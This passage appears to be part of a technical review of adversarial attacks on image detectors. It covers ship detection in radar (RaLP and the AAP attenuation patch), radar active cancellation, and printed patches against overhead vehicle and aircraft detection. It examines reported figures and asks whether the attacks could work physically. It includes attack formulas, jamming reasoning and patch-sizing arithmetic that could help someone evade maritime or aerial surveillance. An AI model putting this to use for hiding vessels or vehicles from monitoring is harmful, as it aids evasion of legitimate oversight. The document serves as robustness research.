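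The case for placing the perturbation on the object is less clear-cut. Speckle comes from many echoes of similar strength, but on parts of a ship, such as a metal corner, one echo dominates, so those pixels are less grainy than the sea relative to their brightness. However, the strength of a corner's echo depends heavily on the radar's viewing angle. If the ship turns slightly before the next pass, the bright points can move or fade, which creates another problem for the attacker even where speckle is weak.

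Confining the perturbation to the target area may also overfit it to the attacker's own model, so that it fails against the model under attack, as Kim, Han and colleagues warn in *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*. They studied classifiers, but the concern applies to detectors too, because a perturbation that avoids the background's speckle also loses any help the background might have provided.

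RaLP is also less practical than the word "local" may suggest. The survey by Ruan and colleagues classifies it as a digital attack that inserts a patch into a finished image. Haifeng Li worked on both the survey and RaLP. The method does not calculate how a hull would have to reflect the radar's pulses to produce the pattern. A ship 200 m long and 30 m wide covers only about 60 pixels in a Sentinel-1 image, so even if a crew could control each pixel's value, they would have very few to set.

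### What a fall of 29% means

The abstract does not specify whether the three falls are percentage points or shares of the original score. If a detector starts at 90%, a fall of 29 points leaves 61% and a relative fall of 29% leaves 64%, and the difference is larger for detectors with lower starting scores.

The table shows how much this could matter. Its starting scores come from Li and colleagues at China's Naval Submarine Academy and are not RaLP's own baselines. They are four-detector averages for the same three datasets, obtained with the detectors' built-in training methods.

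| Dataset | Illustrative starting score | RaLP's reported fall | Score left if points | Score left if relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDD | 89% | 29.0% | 60% | 63% |
| SAR-Ship-Dataset | 85% | 29.9% | 55% | 60% |
| AIR-SARShip | 74% | 32.3% | 42% | 50% |

The gap could be even larger for AIR-SARShip. In the Naval Submarine Academy study, YOLOv3 scored only 46% on that dataset without adversarial training. From that score, a fall of 32.3 percentage points would leave about 14%, while a relative fall of 32.3% would leave about 31%.

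The reported drops are more likely to be in percentage points than relative to the starting score, because papers in this field often write "%" for both. Zhang and colleagues, for example, write 26.8% for the difference between scores of 64.0% and 37.2%. Either way, detectors with starting scores like those in the table would keep most of their accuracy on SSDD and SAR-Ship-Dataset.

The 29-point fall in "detection accuracy" could overstate how useful the attack is for hiding a ship. If the term means average precision and the whole fall came from missed ships, the attack would hide roughly three ships in ten. It would hide fewer if some of the fall came from displaced boxes or high-scoring false alarms. Those odds would be poor for a smuggler who needed to stay hidden on one particular night, but they might satisfy an intruder trying to make a monitoring service less reliable.

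### Would it survive a second pass?

Duan and colleagues also report that RaLP transfers between models and between datasets, but the abstract gives no rates for either. The transfer between models is hard to judge without those rates, since DAG failed to transfer even between two versions of Faster R-CNN.

Transfer between datasets may not test whether an attack works under new speckle. An attacker could develop the method on SSDD and then compute a fresh perturbation for every image in AIR-SARShip. That would show that the method works on other ships and sensors, but the attacker would still have seen each image, including its speckle, before altering it. To test the attack against changing speckle, the attacker would have to fix the pattern in advance and apply it to an unseen image.

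The labels in SSDD, SAR-Ship-Dataset and AIR-SARShip record where ships are but do not identify individual vessels, so accuracy on these datasets can't show whether an adversarial pattern made for a ship in one image still works in a later image of the same ship. A direct test would compute the pattern from one pass, add it unchanged to the same ship in a later pass, and compare its effect with that of one computed from the later pass. Researchers who lack repeat images could replace the speckle in a single image with simulated speckle. This would be much cheaper, but it would leave out changes in the ship's heading and the radar's viewing angle.

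Placing the perturbation where speckle is weaker is sensible. The attack lowered the detector's performance on the three datasets, but these results don't show that the placement keeps the attack working from one pass to the next, which is the main reason a crew would care about speckle.

### Comparing it with whole-image noise

On SSDD, Gao and colleagues reported a fall of 86 points for their whole-image attack, NAA, about three times RaLP's 29.0. This gap doesn't show how much of the effect an attacker loses by leaving the water unchanged, because the two experiments differ in the detector, in how they chose the perturbation and possibly in how they define accuracy. Most importantly, nobody has matched the size of the changes, and there is no single correct way to compare a strong change to a few pixels with a faint change to every pixel.

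Two ships of 20 by 20 pixels would fill about 1.2% of an image 256 pixels square. If every pixel affected the detector equally, changing only those ships as faintly as NAA does would have very little effect. RaLP has a much larger effect, so pixels on the ship must affect the detector far more than average, or RaLP must change them more strongly than NAA does, or both.

Comparisons within a single study are more useful, and Ruan and colleagues give two for classifiers of SAR vehicle chips. One compares an attack that alters a single pixel with a version that adds Otsu's method, a standard way to separate bright areas from dark ones, apparently to keep the altered pixel on the target. With Otsu's method, the success rate fell for all five classifiers, but by very different amounts. It fell from 35.6% to 8.3% for GoogLeNet and from 17.5% to 15.3% for ResNet50.

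The other comparison tested a whole-image perturbation and a patch on ten classifiers. The whole-image perturbation had the higher success rate on seven of them, including EfficientNetV2, where it reached 70.3% compared with 14.5% for the patch. The patch did better on the other three, including both transformers, a newer type of network. Restricting an attack to a small area therefore usually lowers its success rate, but the effect varies so much between models that a result for YOLOv3 doesn't reliably predict results for other detectors.

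Local attacks can degrade detection more than RaLP did. On SAR-Ship-Dataset, the patch that Zhang and colleagues confined to the ship cut YOLOv5's mAP50 by 60.7 points, about twice the drop that RaLP caused in YOLOv3.

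## Darkening the ship: the 2026 attenuation patch

The Adversarial Attenuation Patch (AAP), which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, darkens a ship in the stored image in a calculated pattern. It cut a YOLOv5 detector's mAP50 from 97.9% to 37.2% and raised its miss rate from 4.0% to 41.3%. Zhang and colleagues call AAP physically realisable because a jammer could in principle darken a ship in a radar image. However, they tested it only on stored images, and darkening a real radar echo is much harder than lowering pixel values.

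### Subtracting instead of replacing

An ordinary patch works like a sticker. With $x$ as the image, $\delta$ as the patch and $M$ as the mask that marks its area, the attacked image is

$$x' = x \odot (1-M) + \delta \odot M.$$

The original pixels inside the area disappear. AAP subtracts the patch from them:

$$x' = x - \delta \odot M.$$

If two neighbouring pixels on a ship have brightness 200 and 150, and the patch value is 80 at both, replacement turns both pixels into 80. Subtraction gives 120 and 70, which keeps the difference of 50 between them and preserves some of the ship's structure. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the change hard to notice, whereas a pasted square stands out against dark water. Their sample images support this, but they report no numerical measure of visibility or test with human analysts.

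### Tying the patch to the ship's brightness

Without a limit, the software could subtract so much that the ship turned black. AAP therefore ties the patch's average value to the ship's average brightness. For a patch area $\Omega$ of $h$ by $w$ pixels, it calculates

$$E_x = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} x_{ij}, \qquad E_p = r\,E_x,$$

where $r$ is a fixed ratio. It then shifts the whole patch so that its mean, $\mu_\delta$, becomes $E_p$:

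$$\delta' = \delta - \mu_\delta + E_p.$$

Zhang and colleagues call $E_x$ and $E_p$ energies, though both are simply average pixel values. In a four-pixel example with $r = 0.5$, the arithmetic looks like this:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 200 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Patch before the shift | 0 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Patch after the shift | 40 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
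| Ship minus patch | 160 | 80 | 30 | −30 | 60 |

An image file can't hold a negative brightness, so the last pixel would presumably become 0. Dark pixels are the most likely to reach 0, including any water inside the patch area.

The last step clips extreme values. With $\sigma_\delta$ as the standard deviation of the patch, the final version is

$$\delta^{adv} = \text{clip}\big(\delta',\; E_p - 2\sigma_\delta,\; E_p + 2\sigma_\delta\big).$$

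In the example, $\sigma_\delta$ is about 16, so the limits are roughly 28 and 92 and clipping changes nothing. If the values followed a bell curve, clipping would affect about one in 20. The constraint is loose because the limits widen whenever training gives the patch more contrast. When $2\sigma_\delta$ is larger than $E_p$, the formula as written allows negative patch values, which brighten the pixel when subtracted. AAP therefore darkens the ship on average but not necessarily at every pixel.

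The ratio $r$ controls how much brightness the patch removes. At $r = 0$ the ship keeps its average brightness, and at $r = 1$ the patch removes about as much brightness as the ship has. The paper gives no value for $r$, which matters a good deal when interpreting the results.

### Training over random transformations

The software looks for the patch that causes the largest average loss:

$$\arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L\big(f(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y\big)\big].$$

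Here $f$ is the detector, $L$ its loss, $y$ the correct answer and $t$ a random transformation. The function $A$ applies the patch. At each step the software moves every patch value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, as FGSM does for a whole image:

$$\delta_{i+1} = \delta_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L).$$

The transformations crop the image, rotate it or change its brightness. The software transforms the image, subtracts the patch and then reverses the transformation:

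$$A(\delta,x,t) = t^{-1}\big(t(x) - \delta\odot M\big).$$

Averaging over many versions of an image favours patterns that don't depend on one exact picture. Suppose a pixel change raises the loss by 3 in one version but lowers it by 2 in two others. Its average effect is slightly negative, so keeping it doesn't help the attack. A change that raises the loss by 1 in all three versions does help.

This technique comes from work on ordinary photographs, and its transformations imitate a second radar pass poorly. Rotating a stored image also rotates the shadows and distortions whose direction depends on the radar's position. *A SAR Dataset of Ship Detection for Deep Learning under Complex Backgrounds* (2019), which introduced SAR-Ship-Dataset, similarly avoids flipped images in training because they don't match the radar's geometry. AAP's training also leaves out the new speckle and the change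 in viewing angle that a second pass brings.

### The experiment on SAR-Ship-Dataset

The dataset comes from 102 images taken by China's Gaofen-3 satellite and 108 from Sentinel-1, cut into squares of 256 by 256 pixels. Zhang and colleagues picked 100 test images at random and ran 3,000 training steps for each type of patch. They used the medium-sized YOLOv5-M as the white-box model.

The tests compared AAP with three older patches, AdvPatch, DPatch and RobustDPatch. The mAP50-95 column averages the score over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, so tighter-fitting boxes score higher.

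| Patch | Miss rate | FPPI | mAP50 | mAP50-95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.043 | 97.9% | 69.1% |
| AAP | 0.413 | 1.021 | 37.2% | 16.2% |
| AdvPatch | 0.304 | 0.668 | 64.0% | 48.8% |
| RobustDPatch | 0.087 | 0.143 | 92.2% | 67.5% |
| DPatch | 0.065 | 0.052 | 90.4% | 65.8% |

The paper gives the clean mAP50 as 96.7% in its text but 97.9% in its table. AAP therefore lowers mAP50 by either 59.5 or 60.7 points, which makes little difference to the conclusion. The figures for false positives per image (FPPI) are also odd. An average count over 100 images should have at most two decimal places, such as 1.02, but all five FPPI values have more. They may be averages over several runs, or the team may have used a different number of images.

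The number of ships is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues write that the dataset contains 39,729 ships, but CAESAR-Radi's *SAR Ship Dataset*, the page that distributes it, lists that figure as the number of images. The original release had 59,535 ships in 43,819 images, or 1.36 per image. At that rate, the 100 test images would contain about 136 ships, and AAP's miss rate would mean about 56 missed ships. The margin of error would be roughly eight percentage points either way.

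The clean score of 97.9% probably overstates how well the detector would do on new scenes. The dataset's makers cut neighbouring squares with a 50% overlap and then split them at random, with 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. Away from the edges of the source area, each point falls in four overlapping squares. If one of the four is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is about $1 - 0.3^3$, or 97%. Many test ships may therefore have appeared in training with the same speckle, although the distributors have since removed some repeated images. How this affects an attack is hard to predict.

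### An attack meant to hide ships that also adds false ones

AAP produced about one false detection per image, roughly 24 times the rate without an attack. False detections around a ship could draw attention to it, which is a drawback for a crew trying to go unnoticed.

AAP is trained to maximise the detector's total loss, which rises when a ship's score falls, but also when a box moves off its target or a false ship appears. Training therefore doesn't favour missed ships over other errors. Zhang and colleagues show examples of ships that the detector misses, ships that it still finds with lower confidence, and images with many false detections.

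Some of the false detections may be misplaced boxes on real ships, in which case those ships also count as missed. The scores suggest that under AAP, even the boxes that still count as correct tend to fit their ships badly. With AAP, mAP50-95 is only 44% of mAP50, compared with 71% without an attack and 76% under AdvPatch.

With 136 ships in the test images, AAP would have caused about 51 extra misses and 98 extra false detections. If every newly missed ship had one misplaced box, those boxes would account for 51 of the false detections, and the other 47 would have to be duplicate boxes or false ships elsewhere. An operator would then still see a marker close to nearly every "missed" ship. The sample images rule out this extreme case because some ships disappear completely, but the published totals don't show how many. The 41.3% miss rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of ships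 that AAP hid from an operator.

### The comparison with older patches

All three older patches had random positions, while AAP took its position and size from the dataset's labels, which mark where every ship is. This is reasonable for an attack carried out from a ship, because the crew know where they are, but it makes the comparison of methods unfair, since AAP always changed the pixels that matter most and the others did so only by chance.

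The designs of the older patches make the mismatch clearer. AdvPatch began as an attack on photograph classifiers, and the team adapted it for detection. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that the original AdvPatch did not affect Faster R-CNN, which examines about 20,000 regions in an image. They trained their own patch, DPatch, to make the detector report it as the only object. In photographs, a small DPatch in the corner cut Faster R-CNN's mean average precision from 75.1% to about 1%.

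That result was flawed because DPatch allowed pixel values outside the range that an image can contain, according to *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019). With valid pixel values, DPatch lowered YOLOv3's mAP50 only from 55.4% to 39.6%. Lee and Kolter suspect that a detector can give DPatch's false answer by reporting the patch while still reporting everything else. Their alternative, now known as RobustDPatch, maximises the detector's loss on the real objects. It lowered the score to 13.8%, with the patch at a random position in each photograph.

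RobustDPatch and AAP have the same training objective, but on the radar images mAP50 was 92.2% with RobustDPatch and 37.2% with AAP. The difference must come from something else, such as AAP's position on the ship, its size, the subtraction or the brightness constraint. Zhang and colleagues did not test these separately. The simplest additional experiment would be to place the older patches on the ships too.

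RobustDPatch also had far less training than in its original study, which used 300,000 iterations. Its weak result is still hard to explain given its size. Both it and DPatch were 120 pixels wide, which would be 1.2 km at Sentinel-1's pixel spacing, and covered 22% of each image. If ships are spread evenly over the images, a patch of that size should cover the centres of about 22% of them, so even a blank square would hide many ships. But the miss rate rose by only 2.5 percentage points under DPatch and 4.7 under RobustDPatch. The patches may have landed mostly on water, or the set-up may have differed from the description. Other researchers could check this if, as boremycin reports in *AAP*, the attack's code release, the older patches came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library.

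The paper also lacks a more basic control, a flat patch with the same average value as AAP. Darkening a ship evenly, without an adversarial pattern, should also make it harder to detect because it reduces contrast. If the flat patch lowered mAP50 to, say, 50%, most of AAP's effect would come from dimming, whereas if mAP50 stayed at 90%, most of it would come from the pattern. Shuffling the patch's pixels would be another good test, since it keeps the same brightness and contrast but destroys the pattern. Without such a control or a value for $r$, readers can't tell from the paper how much of the result is adversarial in the usual sense.

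Zhang and colleagues also report that patches made on YOLOv5-M transfer well to larger YOLOv5 models and to YOLOv11, but they give no figures in the text. In 2018, Liu and colleagues tested transfer to a different detector design and found that a DPatch trained on YOLO lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 1.7%. Their patch had the pixel-range flaw, but the same kind of test would suit AAP.

### Why an added signal usually brightens a pixel

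AAP subtracts brightness, but a jammer can only add a signal to the one the ship reflects. The added signal can cancel the reflection if its peaks line up with the reflection's troughs, as in noise-cancelling headphones. This depends on phase, the position of a wave within its cycle. SAR processing produces an amplitude and a phase for each pixel, but SAR-Ship-Dataset stores greyscale images without phase. AAP's pattern therefore specifies how dark each pixel should become, but not what signal would do this.

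Suppose the ship's echo in one pixel has amplitude 1. A jammer adds a signal of amplitude $g$ that should be exactly opposite but has a phase error $\varepsilon$. The power left in the pixel is

$$P = \big|1 - g\,e^{i\varepsilon}\big|^2 = 1 + g^2 - 2g\cos\varepsilon.$$

If the amplitudes match ($g = 1$), the remaining amplitude is $2\sin(\varepsilon/2)$. With an error of 30 degrees, that is $2\sin 15° = 0.52$, and squaring it gives 27% of the original power.

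| Phase error | Amplitude left | Power left |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0% |
| 10° | 0.17 | 3% |
| 30° | 0.52 | 27% |
| 60° | 1.00 | 100% |
| 90° | 1.41 | 200% |
| 180° | 2.00 | 400% |

A phase error of 60 degrees in the jammer's signal leaves the ship's brightness unchanged, and a larger error makes the ship brighter. Microwaves & RF's *Analyzing Active Cancellation Stealth* gives the same limit and describes the technique as largely theoretical. If the phase error is random, a signal matched in amplitude darkens the pixel only one time in three and doubles the pixel's power on average.

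This is a problem for the AAP paper's physical argument, which is inspired by barrage jamming. Barrage jamming covers a radar's view with noise-like signals. Because the noise has no fixed phase relationship to the ship's echo, it always raises the average power in the pixel, to $1 + g^2$. Such jamming can hide a ship by brightening everything around it, but the image would look nothing like AAP's slightly dimmed ship on dark water.

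Partial reduction is easier than complete cancellation. If the jammer's signal has half the echo's amplitude, perfect alignment leaves 25% of the power, a 30-degree error leaves 38%, and the pixel still darkens for errors up to about 75 degrees. So if AAP needs only modest darkening, the phase requirement is less strict than the table suggests. But at this amplitude, a random phase would still brighten the pixel by 25% on average.

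Even a 30-degree phase tolerance is hard to meet. The radar wave travels to the ship and back, so an error of $d$ in the line-of-sight distance between the transmitter and the reflecting surface changes the phase by $720° \times d/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 5 cm, 30 degrees corresponds to about 2 mm. If a ship rolls by one degree, a point 20 m above the transmitter moves sideways relative to it by about 35 cm. AAP would also need to darken each pixel by a different amount, and one signal matched to the ship's total echo would not reproduce that pattern.

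The echo changes with viewing angle. According to Microwaves & RF, the echo of a large aircraft can change by a factor of 10 to 100 when the viewing angle shifts by tenths of a degree. A SAR satellite's viewing angle changes by about 0.14 degrees while it collects an image with 10 m resolution, and by nearly half a degree for 3 m resolution. The cancelling signal might therefore have to change while the radar is collecting the image.

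Timing is another difficulty. In *A Three-Stage Active Cancellation Method Against Synthetic Aperture Radar*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2015) point out that earlier cancellation methods relied mainly on the cancelling signal arriving with the ship's echo, although it may lag behind. Radar software converts delay into distance, so a lag of 100 billionths of a second would put the added signal 15 m too far away. The intended pixel would stay as bright as before, and another could become brighter.

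### Cancellation in the laboratory

Cancellation works on small objects under controlled conditions. In *Tailor-Made Metasurface Camouflage*, Tsukerman, Grotov and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to design arrays of small metal wires and rings that scatter radar waves out of step with a particular object's echo. They built one for a wire polyhedron and measured it in a chamber lined to prevent stray reflections. At one frequency, it reduced the echo by 35 decibels, to about 0.03% of its original power. Across their designs, they report reductions of more than 20 to 30 decibels over a fairly wide band.

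The array needs no transmitter, so it avoids the delay of receiving and resending a pulse. But the polyhedron was only about three wavelengths across, and small misalignments made the array less effective. A 100 m ship is about 2,000 wavelengths long at a 5 cm wavelength. It also moves, and its crew can't redesign the array for every new viewing angle. The experiment is good evidence that cancellation can hide a small, known object, but it provides little evidence about whether cancellation can dim a ship pixel by pixel.

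Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *SAIPAS* and found that no one had demonstrated a physical attack on a SAR recognition network. The attacks researchers call "physical" were all simulations. Their own simulation calculates the echoes of added reflectors and passes them through the radar's image-forming steps before the result goes to a network. AAP skips those steps, so it is further from a physical attack than SAIPAS is.

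Researchers could run a useful intermediate test without a ship or a transmitter. They could take the Sentinel-1 ship images from *The SARFish Dataset and Challenge* (Luckett, McCarthy and colleagues, 2024), which keep the phase and have labels based on xView3. They could then add a cancelling signal to each ship, introduce phase errors of 10, 30 and 60 degrees, convert the result to brightness and run the detector. AAP's published scores correspond to perfect control of every pixel's brightness, and the test would show how quickly the attack weakens as that control gets worse. It would still leave out the ship's motion and the jammer's delay.

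## Patches in optical overhead images: how large they must be

No one had physically attacked a SAR recognition network when Lemeire and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025. However, researchers have printed patches for ordinary cameras and photographed them from above. Some lowered a detector's scores sharply, and others had no effect. The number of image pixels a patch covers probably explains much of the difference, and that number is far more limited in most radar images.

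### The car patches of 2021

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first such tests in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They attacked a YOLOv3 detector retrained on Cars Overhead With Context (COWC), a public collection of aerial photographs. They photographed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. One patch was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m for the car's roof. The other was a set of strips on the ground around the car, so a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the vehicle.

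For each training image, the software adjusted the patch $P$ to reduce

$$L(P) = \max_b s_b + \delta\,\text{NPS}(P) + \gamma\,\text{TV}(P).$$

Here $s_b$ is the objectness score of box $b$, the detector's confidence that the box contains an object of any kind. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. TV, total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The first term always uses the highest objectness score, so the software can't succeed by lowering the score of one box while its duplicates still score highly. The patch also stayed close to the size the real sheet would have in the photograph.

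The team first pasted the patches into stored photographs. The table gives the average fall in objectness.

| Scene and patch | Random pattern | Adversarial patch | Adversarial patch, simulated weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29% | 71% | 62% |
| Side street, ground | 22% | 81% | 71% |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 77% |

They then printed the patches and filmed three cars. On the side street, the roof patches lowered average objectness by 66% to 80%. The ground strips, which had done best in the stored photographs, lowered it by 57% for a grey car and only 25% for a white one. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that the strips must be positioned exactly relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. In the car park, the roof patches lowered objectness by 79% for a blue car, 49% for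 the grey one and 25% for the white one.

Lower objectness doesn't always hide a car. If a car normally scores 0.9, a fall of 66% leaves 0.31, which is below a threshold of 0.5, but a fall of 25% leaves 0.67, and the detector still reports the car. These percentages are averages over many video frames, so the detector may still report a car with a low average score in some frames.

The outdoor test did not include a printed random pattern for comparison, and this matters most for the car-park results. In the stored car-park photographs, a random pattern lowered objectness by 51%. The printed adversarial patch lowered it by about the same amount for the grey car and half as much for the white one, so covering part of the roof with anything might have had the same effect. The side-street results for the roof patch are more convincing, because a random pattern lowered objectness by only 29%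 there.

### Light and weather

On the side street, the roof patch lowered objectness for the grey car by 75% in both sun and shade, and for the white car by 72% in sun and 80% in shade. In the car park, the blue car was in shade and the other two were in sun, so the effect of the light can't be separated from that of the car.

Du and colleagues tested weather only in simulation, using software that added snow, rain, fog and autumn colours to the photographs. These effects weakened the patches by about ten percentage points. Including them in training didn't help. In simulated weather, a roof patch trained with the effects lowered objectness on the side street by 56%, compared with 62% for one trained without them.

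Woo and Lee repeated the digital experiment and also concluded that training with weather has no benefit. But their patches trained with weather lowered mAP more than those trained without it in all three layouts they tried, whether or not the test images included weather. On the side street, the roof patch trained without weather cut mAP from 56.2% to 6.0%, and the one trained with weather cut it to 4.1%. A random roof pattern cut mAP to 20.0%, so covering the roof accounts for about 36 of the 50 points lost with the patch trained without weather. Their table of physical results repeats the figures from 2021, so it doesn't report a second outdoor test.

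### A patch that failed from a drone

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, got a very different result. They tested RobustDPatch, Lee and Kolter's patch, against four versions of Faster R-CNN. The smaller of their two patches cut mean average precision from 45% to 19% when pasted into stored COWC images. They then fixed a printed sheet 1.2 m square to the roof of a Jeep in the Californian desert and filmed it, mostly from about 120 m up. They found no frame in which the patch worked as intended.

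The team suspects that scale was the main problem. One digital patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite photographs with 0.3 m pixels, or 48 m on the ground. The printed sheet was about 40 times smaller and would be only four pixels across there. It covered more pixels in the drone footage, but the attack was sensitive to slight changes in scale. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size made it useless. The printing was probably not the problem, since close-up phone photographs of the sheets still produced false detections.

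Du and colleagues trained each patch at its real size, on photographs of the street or car park where they would use it, while Hartnett and colleagues trained on other places and varied the scale for only one patch. RobustDPatch also tends to create false detections on the patch itself, which makes it a poor way to hide the vehicle underneath. Hartnett and colleagues tested only one Jeep, which is too few to support their conclusion that such attacks pose no serious threat to overhead detectors, but their results are a fair warning that patches trained at the wrong scale may not work.

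### How much of the pattern reaches the camera

A patch $s$ metres wide spans $s/g$ pixels in an image with pixels of $g$ metres. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, use this relation to limit the detail in their patches during training. If the design has $R$ elements from side to side, the number that share one image pixel, counted along one side, is

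$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}.$$

The decal was 2 m wide with 256 elements per side, and the images had 5.6 cm pixels, so each pixel spans about 7.2 elements in each direction ($\rho \approx 7.2$). Each pixel therefore blends about 51 elements (7.2 squared) into one colour. In the image, the pattern is about 36 pixels wide whatever the printer's resolution, and training that ignores this limit wastes effort on detail that disappears.

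Even with the limit built in, the decals barely affected detectors. In simulation, adversarial decals raised the failure rate of each of the four detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points over ordinary decals of the same size. The team also printed decals for model cars and photographed them at a matching scale, but none succeeded. They put the upper bound on the true success rate at 13.3%, consistent with about 21 failures in a row at 95% confidence. The simulated success rate of 12.1% falls below that bound, so the physical test was too small to rule it out.

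### How much of the target a patch must cover

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, measured patch size as a share of the target. They digitally pasted patches onto aircraft in overhead images and scored a YOLOv2 detector against its own detections in the unaltered images. A patch covering 4% of the aircraft's bounding box (one fifth of its width and height) cut average precision to 5.6%, while random noise of the same size cut it to 52.3%. At 1% of the area, average precision was 37.8% with the adversarial patch and 94.0% with noise. The larger patch hid more aircraft from the detector, but much of its effect came from covering part of each aircraft.

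Aircraft vary widely in size, so *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2021) scales a single "universal" pattern to fit each one. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision on three datasets.

| Dataset | No patch | With patch | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | 93.1% | 44.9% | 48.2 |
| NWPU VHR-10 | 88.1% | 64.2% | 23.9 |
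| RSOD | 92.0% | 71.8% | 20.2 |

On the last two datasets, the detector kept most of its accuracy. The patch also worked against other detector designs, lowering average precision by a mean of about 24 points for YOLOv5 and 19 for Faster R-CNN across the three datasets. These were digital tests, and the main comparison was with other adversarial patches rather than plain ones.

Lu and colleagues also varied the pattern's initial size from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels. The software then rescaled it to the aircraft, so this mostly tested how much detail the pattern needs. Average precision on DOTA was 62.3% with the 10 by 10 pattern and lowest, at 44.9%, with the 30 by 30 pattern.

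For ships, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, used HRSC2016, a set of 1,061 optical images. Attackers often make a patch more robust by randomly darkening or blurring the training images or adding rain to them. When the whole image is altered, the changed background can cause false detections that are unrelated to the patch and distort the training. The team therefore altered only the areas containing ships. The table gives the attack success rate on three sizes of YOLOv5.

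| Detector | Random patch | No augmentation | Whole image | Ships only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-M (medium) | 7.1% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| YOLOv5-S (small) | 10.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% | 49.3% |
| YOLOv5-N (smallest) | 7.6% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 58.0% |

Augmenting only the ships clearly helped on the medium model, by 12 points. The differences on the other two models were about one point and could be chance, since the test images contain perhaps 1,200 ships. In the transfer results, the table gives 49.9% for a patch trained on the medium model and tested on the smallest, but the text describes a gain that would make it 39.7%, so one of the two is apparently a misprint.

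Liu and colleagues attribute their modest success rates to the patch being small compared with a real ship, but a larger patch is expensive and easier to notice. *Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection* (2025) proposes using several small patches and reports 88.3% success with three of them on RSOD. A patch can also reveal its target. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) found that most of the patches it tested were easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide.

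### An attack that held up at long range

One attack did keep working as its targets shrank. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf tested it at TNO, a Dutch research institute, on videos of military and civilian vehicles filmed from the side, rather than from above, at ranges of 1,000 to 4,500 m. The attack made a YOLOv3 detector miss vehicles at every range, although the team had trained the attack only on vehicles at 1,500 m. In daytime infrared video, the detector's average mAP50 at the other ranges fell from 55% to 7%.

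The mean reduction was 88.6%, and the smallest was 77.8%, at 2,500 m. The abstract gives a median reduction above 95%, but the paper's figures for the seven ranges have a median of about 90%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the pattern mattered. At 4,500 m, the detector scored only 10% without an attack, so an attack could lower the score by at most 10 percentage points.

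The team's "patch" is a faint overlay on the whole frame, like the 2023 attack on SSDD. Software adds it after the camera has taken the picture, so it has the same size and strength in pixels whatever the distance to the vehicle. A printed sheet seen through the same lens would cover only a ninth as many pixels at 4,500 m as at 1,500 m. The experiment is therefore good evidence about an intruder in the camera's data stream but very weak evidence about printed patches. The overlay's effect also depended heavily on the sensor. One made for visible light lowered the infrared scores by only 7% by day and 2% at night.

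### The same arithmetic for radar

A 100 m ship is 10 pixels long at Sentinel-1's 10 m pixel spacing. A 7 m vehicle is about 23 pixels long in a radar image with 0.3 m spacing, but less than one pixel long in a Sentinel-1 image. The table compares patches from the optical tests with hypothetical radar patches one fifth as long as their targets. That ratio is the larger of the two that Adhikari and colleagues used when they placed a single patch on top of an aircraft.

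| Patch | Width on the ground | Pixel spacing | Pixels from side to side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decal from Shrestha and colleagues | 2 m | 5.6 cm | 36 |
| Roof sheet from Du and colleagues, at COWC's scale | 1.2 m | 15 cm | 8 |
| The same sheet in a satellite photograph | 1.2 m | 30 cm | 4 |
| One fifth of a 7 m vehicle, fine SAR | 1.4 m | 30 cm | 5 |
| One fifth of a 100 m ship, Sentinel-1 | 20 m | 10 m | 2 |
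| DPatch in the 2026 SAR study | 1,200 m | 10 m | 120 |

The patch on the ship would be two pixels long, but Sentinel-1's resolution is about 20 m, so those two pixels are largely the same measurement. The attacker could make one spot on the ship brighter or darker but could hardly form a pattern. Showing all the detail of a 30 by 30 design would take a patch 300 m wide, three times the length of the ship.

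The last row gives the patch size Zhang and colleagues used for DPatch and RobustDPatch, their two fixed-size baselines. A patch this size covers 22% of each test image. At 10 m spacing, it would be a floating object twelve times as long as a 100 m ship. At 0.3 m spacing, it would be 36 m wide, the length of five of the vehicles. A digital test with a patch this large does not represent a realistic physical attack at either spacing.

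### Why print does not work on radar

Sharper radar images would give an attacker more pixels, but a printed patch would still barely change them. Paint and ink change which colours of visible light a surface reflects. They have almost no effect on how it reflects a radar wave 5 cm long, which depends mainly on the surface's shape, roughness and electrical properties.

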